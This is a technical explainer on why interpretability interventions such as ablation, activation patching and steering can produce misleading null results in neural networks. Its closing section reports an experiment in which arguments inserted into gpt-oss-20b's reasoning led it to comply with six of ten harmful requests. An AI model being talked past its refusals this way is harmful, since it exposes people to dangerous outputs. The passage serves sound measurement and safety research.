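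The definition of "inactive" matters when the activation function is smoother than ReLU. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) counts a neuron as dead if its maximum activation on the test data is below 0.01. By this measure, every neuron in the last block of ViT-L/16, an image model, is dead. Many such models use GELU, whose output can fall to about −0.17, so a neuron could count as dead and still contribute to the output. A threshold on the absolute value of the activation would detect such neurons.

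### Experts that receive no test tokens

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight from the router. An expert outside the top $k$ contributes nothing. If no token in the test set reaches it, any edit to its weights leaves every output unchanged.

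The mixture-of-experts models in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) have 128 experts per layer and use eight for each token. If the router chose uniformly and independently, a given expert in a given layer would miss each token with probability $120/128$, and would miss a whole 20-token prompt with probability

$$\left(\frac{120}{128}\right)^{20}\approx0.275$$

If a model routes each token to one-sixteenth of its experts, chosen uniformly and independently for each token, about 28% of 20-token prompts would never use a given expert. With 100 tokens, the figure drops to 0.16%. The newer Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the subject of *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), uses eight of 256 experts per token, plus one that processes every token. On the same assumptions, about 53% of 20-token prompts would never use a given one of the 256.

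Real routing is less even. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded the routing of a 35-billion-parameter model on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code. At most one expert per layer was never used. But in each layer, the 64 experts used most for Wikipedia text overlapped by only 16.4% with the 64 used most for code, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

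On Wikipedia text, the busier half of the experts accounted for 88.8% of the routing. If that share reflects how often the router picks them, an average expert in the other half receives about 0.7% of tokens, and about 87% of 20-token prompts would send it no tokens. A calculation that assumes uniform routing can therefore greatly overestimate the chance that a prompt reaches a rarely used expert.

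Adding more text of the same kind may not test more of a model's experts. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) identified the 128 most important experts in DeepSeek-R1 for each of four mathematics competition datasets, and the sets overlapped by more than 84%. Testing the remaining experts requires text on other subjects.

Some pruning methods rate a component as unimportant when they have no data on it. *UMoE* (2026) scores each expert by the average size of its weighted output on the tokens it receives, and gives a score of zero to any expert that receives no tokens. This is reasonable for choosing experts for one subject, but the zero doesn't show what role the expert plays in other subjects.

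One remedy is to choose test inputs separately for each expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) evaluates descriptions of experts using passages in which at least one token reaches the expert and passages in which none does. The same split would work for ablations. Ablating the expert can have an effect on the first group but should have exactly zero effect on the second, so a non-zero result there would point to a bug.

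The intervention can also change the routing, because editing experts in one layer changes the input to routers in later layers (*MoEEdit*, 2026). *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) measured the overlap between the experts chosen before and after 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, calculated as the number chosen both times divided by the number chosen at either time. On the edited prompts, the overlap was 24% to 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87% to 90% after MoEEdit, which aims to keep routing stable. Researchers who edit several layers therefore need to record the routing in the edited model as well as in the original.

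### A low-rank adapter at the start of training

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update:

$$W=W_0+\alpha BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Training normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so that the adapter has no effect at first. While $B=0$, replacing $A$ with any other matrix also has no effect, because $W$ is still $W_0$. The gradients of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ are

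$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A}=\alpha B^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial B}=\alpha\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}A^{\top}$$

The gradient for $A$ is zero at the start, but the gradient for $B$ usually isn't, so the first update makes $B$ non-zero. After that, changes to $A$ can affect the output. Testing other inputs before the first update would not reveal the role of $A$, but repeating the test after some training would.

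In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how this zero can distort a comparison. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks in sequence and measured how much the loss on earlier tasks rose. To limit this forgetting, they trained only some of the adapter's parameters, choosing them either at random or by the size of their gradients before training. Every parameter in $A$ had a score of zero, so the gradient method could choose only from $B$, while the random method chose from both matrices.

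This comparison showed no significant difference over five seeds, with the loss rising by 0.437 with the gradient method and 0.428 with the random one. Sun and colleagues then made both methods choose the same number of parameters from $B$. The random method led to less forgetting in all seven seeds: the loss rose by an average of 0.294, against 0.449 with the gradient method. The two comparisons come from separate sessions, so only the differences within each are informative. The evidence comes from one small model, and the results for accuracy were inconclusive. Even so, the original null result was not evidence that the selection rule didn't matter, because the two methods had been choosing from different parameters.

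### Attention weights that give the same output

Attention weights are activations, since the model computes them for each input. A head combines the values of many tokens into one vector, so different weights can produce the same vector. Brunner, Liu and colleagues worked out when this happens in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019).

Consider one query that attends to $n$ tokens. Let the row vector $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ contain its attention weights, and let row $j$ of the matrix $T$ be the value of token $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix. The head's contribution is $aT$. A change $\tilde a$ to the weights has no effect if $\tilde aT=0$, because then

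$$(a+\tilde a)T=aT$$

The changes that satisfy this condition form the left null space of $T$, which has dimension $n-\operatorname{rank}(T)$. The values have only $d_h$ coordinates, where $d_h$ is the width of the head, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_h$, even after the output matrix maps them into the wider residual stream. For 128 tokens and a head of width 64,

$$\dim\{\tilde a:\tilde aT=0\}\ \ge\ 128-64=64$$

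Attention weights must also sum to one, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero. This adds one equation, which amounts to adding a column of ones to $T$. The rank of the enlarged matrix $[T,\mathbf{1}]$ is at most 65, so

$$\dim\{\tilde a:\tilde aT=0,\ \tilde a\mathbf{1}=0\}\ \ge\ 128-65=63$$

Finally, the new weights can't be negative. Softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so a small enough step in any of these 63 directions keeps every weight positive. The step may have to be tiny if the head puts nearly all its attention on one token.

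Different attention weights can give the same output even with three tokens and a head of width one. If the values are 1, 0 and −1, the weights $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ give an output of $0.5-0.2=0.3$, and the weights $(0.6,0.1,0.3)$ also give 0.3. The only changes to the weights that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights are multiples of the difference between these two sets, $(0.1,-0.2,0.1)$.

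In BERT, the model that Brunner and colleagues studied, every position attends to the whole text. In a decoder-only model, position $i$ has only $i$ attention weights, so the argument guarantees alternative weights only when $i$ is larger than the head width plus one.

Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention" to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Effective attention is the original weight vector minus its projection onto the left null space of $T$. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, $(0.15,0,-0.15)$, which again gives an output of 0.3. Effective attention can therefore have negative entries and need not sum to one.

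"On Identifiability in Transformers" compares BERT's original attention weights with its effective attention, which leaves out the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the two were identical below 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the text became longer. In the middle layers, the original weights peaked on BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage. The effective attention had no such peak, so that part of the weights did not affect the output.

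Deleting the separator can still change the output. In the example, the middle token has a value of zero and no effective attention, but if we removed it, softmax would share its weight of 0.3 between the other two tokens, and the output would rise from 0.3 to 0.43.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

These results help to clarify an earlier dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave equivalent predictions, and argued that a particular set of weights therefore can't count as a useful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises their objection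 as "existence does not entail exclusivity".

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights show that attention can't be uniquely recovered from the prediction, not that it has no effect. In the three-token example, two sets of weights give an output of 0.3, but a third, $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$, gives 0.1.

Some alternative attention weights must also exist for algebraic reasons. Suppose a simple classifier has one attention layer followed by a linear layer that produces a single score. Keeping the score fixed gives one equation that the attention weights must satisfy, and keeping their sum fixed gives another. For a 200-word review, the weights can therefore change in at least 198 independent directions without affecting the score. How far they can change before one becomes negative depends on the model and the text, so finding very different alternatives was still informative.

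A later paper, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), treats alternative attention weights as relevant only if the head could produce them from its own queries and keys. With the keys fixed, a query of width 64 can produce only a 64-dimensional family of attention patterns, and keeping the output fixed generally imposes 64 equations. Except in special cases, this leaves only isolated alternatives rather than a continuous range. The large null space therefore matters mainly when a researcher overwrites the attention weights directly.

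*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends attention as an explanation and notes that the 2019 experiments didn't use full transformers. It proposes "efficient attention", which removes only the changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights. In the example, both sets of weights become $(0.483,0.333,0.183)$. Naim and Asher took alternative weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's setup that gave the same predictions as the original weights, and found that both had the same efficient attention up to numerical precision. Replacing one efficient attention with another changed the predictions. This supports the view that the alternatives had changed only a part of the weights that couldn't affect the output.

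However, the claim that efficient attention is never negative is wrong. With the same three values and weights of $(0.98,0.01,0.01)$, efficient attention is about $(0.82,0.33,-0.15)$. It therefore isn't always a probability distribution, which was supposed to be its main advantage over effective attention.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still cautions that attention scores may not identify explanations. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B. They found no effect on retrieval from context in either model, and concluded that attention of this kind mostly reflects what the model does rather than causing it.

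At a distance of five tokens, the intervention raised attention to the chosen words by 16% to 24%. The paper reports null results at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, but acknowledges that the change in attention was not measured there. The intervention may simply have been too weak at those distances.

### Measuring whether the inputs engage the part

A test can reveal an effect only if the intervention changes what the modified part passes to the rest of the network. Let $u(x)$ be that output on input $x$, and $u'(x)$ the same output after the intervention. Researchers can measure

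$$D(x)=\lVert u'(x)-u(x)\rVert$$

If $D(x)$ is zero for every test input, no readout further along the network can change. The suitable measurement depends on the intervention.

| Intervention | What to measure on the test inputs |
|---|---|
| Patching an activation | The distance between the two runs' activations at that site |
| Ablating a neuron | How often it is active, and the size of what it then adds to the stream |
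| Ablating or editing an expert | How many tokens reach it, and how much its output changes on them |
| Changing a weight matrix by $\Delta W$ | The size of $\Delta W\,h$, where $h$ is the input to the matrix |
| Changing $A$ in an adapter by $\Delta A$ | The size of $\alpha B\,\Delta A\,h$ |
| Changing attention weights by $\tilde a$ | The size of $\tilde aT$ |

A weight edit $\Delta W$ can be large even when $\Delta W\,h$ is zero on every test input. Some editing methods impose this condition for facts that the edit should preserve.

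Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether common statistics about experts, such as how often the router uses them, predict the effect of removing them. They ablated only experts that were active at the token being tested, so an unused expert could not be the reason for a zero effect. They also recorded how far each ablation moved the residual stream. In OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, the average movement was small but not zero in the first layer (0.0041) and about 41 times larger in the last (0.1697).

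An intervention can also seem to have no effect because it affects only a few of the inputs tested. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,000, and ablating it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5, the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0005. A researcher could easily mistake this for no effect. Reporting the loss separately for tokens on which the neuron is active would show the increase of 0.5.

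## Effects hidden by redundancy and compensation

An intervention can change what a component passes on without changing the model's output, because other components may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. Ablating components one at a time can therefore give a null result for every part of a mechanism, even though the model depends on that mechanism.

### Two pathways to the same answer

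An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output $Y=A\lor B$ is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$.

If a researcher sets $A$ to 0, the output still equals $X$, because $B$ also carries $X$. Setting only $B$ to 0 has no effect either. Setting both to 0 makes the output 0 for every input, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 1.

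The same redundancy makes it hard to identify which part of the network produces the behaviour. Researchers often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a subnetwork they think produces it, and test the circuit by ablating everything outside it. Here the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all reproduce the model's output. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates $\{A,B\}$, the only one that describes the model correctly, and leaves the other two tied. Simplicity can't decide between them, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the model unchanged.

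Further interventions can distinguish the circuits. The table compares the model's output with each circuit's output under these interventions. Intervening on a node that a circuit leaves out doesn't change that circuit's output, because the node stays at 0.

| Intervention | Input $X$ | Model | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A,B\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
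| Set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 rules out $\{B\}$, and setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$. The appendix uses these two interventions to show that only $\{A,B\}$ fits. Setting $A$ to 0 also rules out $\{A\}$, because the model still gives the right answer and the circuit doesn't. Ablating both nodes shows that they matter but gives the same output for all three circuits.

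Adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that fit the results. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, because the redundant pathways may differ between inputs.

### Self-repair in language models

After an ablation in a language model, later components often change their output in a way that partly restores the behaviour, an effect called self-repair. Wang and colleagues (2022) found an early example in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", where the right next word is "Anna". They traced the model's ability to complete these sentences to 26 attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated the name movers, other heads took over part of their function.

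In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed self-repair partly to LayerNorm and partly to a few later neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, review this work and propose a single mechanism, in which the later components were already opposing the earlier one before the ablation. Suppose a component adds 4 to the margin by which the right answer's logit beats the wrong one's, and a later neuron responds to that component by subtracting 1.5. Ablating the component removes the 4, but it also removes the signal the neuron responds to, so the margin falls by only 2.5. The neuron's contribution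 rises from −1.5 to 0, which looks like repair even though the neuron follows the same rule as before.

To test this idea, they asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

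Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it in steps. If $m$ is the average of a core neuron's activations on a statement and its partner, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

A dose of $\lambda=1$ leaves the activation unchanged, $\lambda=0$ sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and $\lambda=-1$ swaps in its value on the partner statement. Ordinary ablations also fall on this scale. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes beyond a full swap. With activations of 3 and 2.8, the same zero ablation is a dose of −29. Setting a neuron to zero on every prompt therefore applies a different dose to each, often one that no natural input would produce.

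At each dose, they measured how much a later direction $r$, such as a single neuron's output, supported the right answer. They patched $r$ with its value on the partner statement, under the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. Between $\lambda=-1$ and $\lambda=1$, this contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$ responds to the core. It is −1.5 for the neuron in the example above. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions, chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 of them. It was negative in 52, which they call counterweights, and positive in the other 16. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

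One counterweight in Gemma lowered the right answer's margin by 2.1 in the unmodified model, summed over true and false statements, but raised it by 1.1 after a full swap of the core. The main example from Qwen still lowered the margin after a full swap, and raised it only at larger doses, outside the range of natural activations.

The straight lines are evidence against the idea that these directions stay inactive until something breaks, but they don't rule out every other smooth curve. The evidence also comes from only one task, which has a one-word answer. Because the directions were a selected group, the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the rest of the network. Some support comes from a different task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

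A compensating neuron hides an effect differently from a redundant pathway. If the later neuron in the example subtracted 4 instead of 1.5, the component would have no net effect on the margin at any dose. To see the component's direct contribution of 4, a researcher would have to hold the neuron at its original value while changing the component. With $A$ and $B$, the researcher can reveal an effect just by setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0.

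### How much could come from renormalisation

Normalisation could also produce apparent repair, because it rescales the final residual stream. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the remaining contributions have a larger effect on the logits, even though no other component has changed its output.

Ahmad and colleagues worked out how large this effect could be in their experiments. Let $g$ be the size of the final stream in the original model divided by its size in the altered one. If only the scale had changed, a contribution of $E_r^0$ would become $gE_r^0$, a change of

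$$(g-1)E_r^0$$

Since $g$ is always positive, rescaling can't turn opposition into support. Several counterweights did make that switch.

They then measured $g$ on 50 pairs of statements in each of three model families, at doses down to −7, and found values between 0.89 and 1.16. Rescaling explained the most for a Qwen neuron with an original contribution of −2.86 and a $g$ of 0.89. Even there, rescaling alone would have raised the contribution by only about 0.315, or 4.5% of the observed rise of 6.94. In half of the tabulated cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

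These figures apply to swaps and don't contradict what Rushing and Nanda found for ablations. A swap replaces one signal with another, and at a large dose it can increase the norm of the residual stream. Deleting a component usually reduces that norm, so rescaling could account for more of the apparent repair after a deletion than after a swap. A researcher can measure how much of the repair comes from rescaling by repeating the deletion with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value.

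### When interaction cancels an effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why activation patching can miss an important component. Let $a$ be a clean input, $a'$ an altered one, and $Y(a,M(a'))$ the output when the model runs on $a$ but component $M$ has its value from $a'$. Patching the altered activation into the clean run measures the natural indirect effect,

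$$\text{NIE}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))$$

Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the altered one, measures the pure indirect effect,

$$\text{PIE}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')$$

The two differ by an interaction term, which depends on what the rest of the model is doing:

$$\text{NIE}=\text{PIE}+\text{INT}$$

In the two-pathway example, let the clean input be $X=1$ and the altered input $X=0$. Patching $A=0$ into the clean run does not change the output, so the NIE is 0. Patching $A=1$ into the altered run raises the output from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1. The interaction is therefore −1, which cancels the pure effect.

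If the output required both nodes ($Y=A\land B$), the result would be reversed, with an NIE of 1 and a PIE of 0, because restoring $A$ alone does nothing while $B$ is still 0. Patching in either direction can therefore give a null result for a node that the computation needs.

The cancellation in GPT-2 small is nearly as complete for one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared sentences like the one about Anna and Tom with versions in which no name appears twice. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, the average effects of this head on the logit difference between the two names were

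$$0.294=2.575-2.281$$

One head had the largest pure effect in the model but ranked only twelfth by NIE, the version of patching that researchers now use most.

Ranking heads by PIE instead would miss others. Nine heads in the circuit help detect that a name has appeared before, and their PIEs are small or near zero because the altered prompts contain no repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one does by PIE.

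The size of the interaction depends on how different the two prompts are and on how far the rest of the network departs from a linear function. In symbols,

$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is an average of the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream. If later layers respond linearly, $\bar H$ is zero and the two directions of patching agree.

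The NIE and PIE rankings also nearly agree when the prompts are very similar. Their correlation was 0.996 on a test of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where one word changes between singular and plural. On the name task, where the altered prompts had no repeated name, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Only swapping the two names reduces the interaction in GPT-2 small, but four heads that matter for the task then drop out of the top 26. More similar prompts make patching easier to interpret, but patching can then miss components that matter.

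This problem is nearly absent from some benchmarks for interpretability methods. They use small transformers that researchers compile from written programs, and in 99 of 129 programs the interaction was effectively zero throughout. A method that does well on these benchmarks may still miss components in a trained model.

Interactions also arise between groups of components. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on the name task by 3.68, but ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by about 4.75. The heads outside the circuit helped when the circuit was intact, since ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit was ablated, they pushed the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

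### Patching that works where ablation does not

Patching and ablation can also disagree in a simple model with no interactions. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a decision that depends on the sign of a score, which is a sum of contributions from several components, or carriers. Let $c_i(x)$ be the contribution of carrier $i$ on input $x$. Patching the carrier from a donor input $x_A$ into a receiver $x_B$ changes the receiver's score by

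$$c_i(x_A)-c_i(x_B)$$

whereas ablating it changes the score by

$$-c_i(x_B)$$

Suppose two carriers each contribute 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching one carrier raises the receiver's score from −1 to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating one carrier raises it only to −0.5, so the decision stays the same. If a carrier contributed 0 on the receiver, ablating it there would leave even the score unchanged, but patching it could still have a large effect.

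This pattern can arise without redundancy, although Khemais attributes it to redundancy. With a single carrier and a constant of −0.5, the scores are 0.5 and −1. Patching again takes the receiver to 0.5, and ablation takes it to −0.5. The two methods disagree because patching tests how the carrier differs between two inputs, while ablation tests its level on one. So a successful patch followed by a null ablation isn't enough to show that the model has a backup. The same caution applies to model editing, where edits can succeed at many different layers.

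A small trained transformer showed a similar gap. It read a list of keys and values, then a marker and one more key. The marker indicated whether to look up that key directly or translate it first with a fixed table. In a test on 20 pairs of inputs, patching the output of the first feed-forward block between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that feed the same site left 57% of answers correct in the receiver's format. The ablation had a clear effect, but it didn't show that the component was necessary in most cases.

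### Many circuits for one behaviour

The example with $A$ and $B$ has three perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 85 in a small XOR network, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network that could implement them, and found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

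As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. These counts are too low, because the search left out the denser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

Preferring sparser circuits didn't leave only one explanation here either. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

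These networks are tiny compared with a language model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether different reasonable choices of method lead to the same circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. The choices included the search method, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the prompts, and every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

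Some of that variation reflects differences in size, but the circuits also differed in where they located the behaviour. About 48% placed it mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. Even among circuits of equal size, two analyses gave different locations 27% of the time. Still, at equal sizes, the circuits led to more consistent conclusions than random circuits did, so they weren't arbitrary.

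This is strong evidence that results depend on the analyst's choices, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many equally good circuits. Mahale did not restrict the comparison to circuits with equal scores, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that all computed XOR without error. This evidence does not settle whether pretrained language models have many equally faithful circuits.

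A part can affect the output even if a perfect circuit leaves it out. Suppose an output is $a+n-m$, with $a=1$ and $n=m=2$. The full network outputs 1, and so does the circuit $\{a\}$, because $n$ and $m$ cancel. But removing $n$ alone changes the output from 1 to −1. A perfect circuit can also include a part whose removal changes nothing, as $\{A\}$ does in the two-pathway example. A circuit's score measures what the network does when everything outside the circuit is removed. To learn whether a part has an effect, a researcher has to change that part while the rest of the network is running.

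### Joint and graded interventions

A researcher can test for a backup by measuring a component's effect twice, first in the intact model and then after ablating the components that might be doing the same job. In GPT-2 small, ablating head 2 in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by only 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues had ablated the name mover heads. Another head's effect changed from −0.36 to 0.24, which means it went from hurting performance to helping it.

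The heads' labels predicted these results poorly. Three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. A single head's interaction with the rest of the model was also a poor predictor. For head 2 in layer 10, this interaction was only −0.07, so patching that head in both directions would have given little evidence of a backup.

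Joint ablations can also hide an effect. In one of the small transformers that Khemais trained, ablating a single attention head produced a specific wrong answer on 93% of inputs that required a direct lookup. Ablating the head together with the feed-forward block in the same layer left 99.7% of direct lookups correct but caused errors on 97.7% of the inputs that required translation. A researcher who tried only the joint ablation and tested it only on direct lookups would have found almost no effect.

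It therefore helps to vary the strength of an intervention as well as the set of components. A counterweight that is always active responds in proportion to the dose, so its contribution changes linearly. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure would stay flat at first and then change. The doses should include values that turn a component on where it is normally off, since setting $A$ to 1 reveals effects that setting it to 0 does not. Interventions on different components can also interact. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing both neurons moved the later directions more than changing either one, and at low doses the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

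Measuring single heads is cheap. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, patching each one in both directions takes 288 patched runs and two ordinary runs for each pair of prompts. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible:

| Heads ablated together | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| One | 144 |
| Two | 10,296 |
| Three | 487,344 |
| Any subset of the 26-head circuit | About 67 million |
| Any subset of all 144 heads | About $2\times10^{43}$ |

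Using five doses for each head in a pair would multiply the second row by 25. A joint ablation may also have no effect because a third pathway remains or the readout is saturated, so there is no natural stopping point.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest grouping components by function to narrow the search. This worked for the name task because Wang and colleagues had already identified the groups by hand. When the groups are unknown, researchers can instead ablate one set of important components and then re-measure each of the others. This takes less compute, at most one extra run per head for each prompt, but it finds only components whose effect depends on the chosen set.

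## Readouts that fail to register a real change

An intervention can change a network's output and still give a null result because the measurement misses the change. The readout may be too coarse or already at its limit, or a shortcut for estimating the effect may be inaccurate. Other null results occur because rounding erases an edit before the model runs or, in the simplest case, because the software never applies the intervention.

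### Accuracy and greedy decoding

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90. An ablation lowers this to 0.55. Accuracy and greedy decoding depend only on which token is most likely, and that is still "Paris", so neither readout changes.

With two tokens, the probability of Paris depends only on the difference $d$ between the two logits, through $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$. The table shows what three ablations do to each readout.

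| Logit difference | Probability of Paris | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 → 0.2 | 0.900 → 0.550 | Paris → Paris |
| 0.2 → −0.1 | 0.550 → 0.475 | Paris → Rome |
| 8.0 → 6.0 | 0.9997 → 0.9975 | Paris → Paris |

An ablation that removes 2.0 from the logit difference can leave the answer unchanged, while one that removes only 0.3 flips it. A researcher who measures only accuracy would call the component with the smaller effect decisive and the other irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against both mistakes. They prefer the logit difference for exploratory work because it shows partial effects and components contribute to it roughly linearly.

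A count of flipped answers can misrepresent the effect of steering. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which collects measurement failures from a single research programme on refusal and moral judgement, describes an example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding a "harmfulness" direction to the model's activations on 100 test items flipped none of the replies between compliance and refusal, but it moved the average margin between the two replies from −1.8 to −3.9. No reply could flip because the margin was already on the safe side and moved further in that direction. Random directions of the same length pushed the margins towards zero and flipped many replies that had small margins (61% at the 95th percentile of 20 directions).

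If a score stays exactly the same, or generated text matches word for word, the readout may be missing a real change. Recording the logit difference for every prompt addresses this, but it misses a change that raises both logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that general damage to a model can look like an improvement if the model started out confident in the wrong answer. They therefore suggest using several metrics, which adds little computation once the model has run.

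### Outcomes at their ceiling or floor

Probabilities can also fail to show an effect, even though they are continuous. In the last row of the table, a drop of 2.0 in the logit difference lowers the probability of Paris by only 0.2 percentage points. If the difference started at 1.0, the same drop would lower the probability by 46 points. The log-probability has the same problem when the probability is near one. When Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, the log-probability of the right answer levelled off after layer 17.

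Behavioural measures can also saturate. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text at the start of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, arguing either that a request was harmful or that it was harmless. Arguing for harm made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, but arguing for harmlessness did not make it comply with any of seven harmful ones. This gave an asymmetry score of 1.0, as if reasoning could only push the model towards refusal.

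The harmful requests were already at the ceiling, because the model refused them without any inserted text, while the harmless ones had room to move. The confidence interval was another warning sign. It had a width of zero, because resampling seven identical results always gives the same seven results. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size, the 95% upper bound on the true flip rate was about $3/7\approx0.43$. An exact calculation gives

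$$1-0.05^{1/7}\approx0.35$$

Hardly any requests produced a refusal rate near one half, so the next experiment could not rely on the usual remedy of choosing borderline cases. It instead used progressively stronger arguments that the request was harmless. With the strongest arguments, the model complied with six of ten harmful requests, and with five of ten in a replication. A rate of 0.6 is above both upper bounds, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the earlier zero. The stronger arguments probably mattered too.

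A continuous score based on the model's activations also moved towards compliance as the arguments grew stronger. But about one in five random directions gave a shift as large, so Reblitz-Richardson relied only on the count of flipped replies. A more sensitive readout still needs a control to show that it measures the intended quantity.

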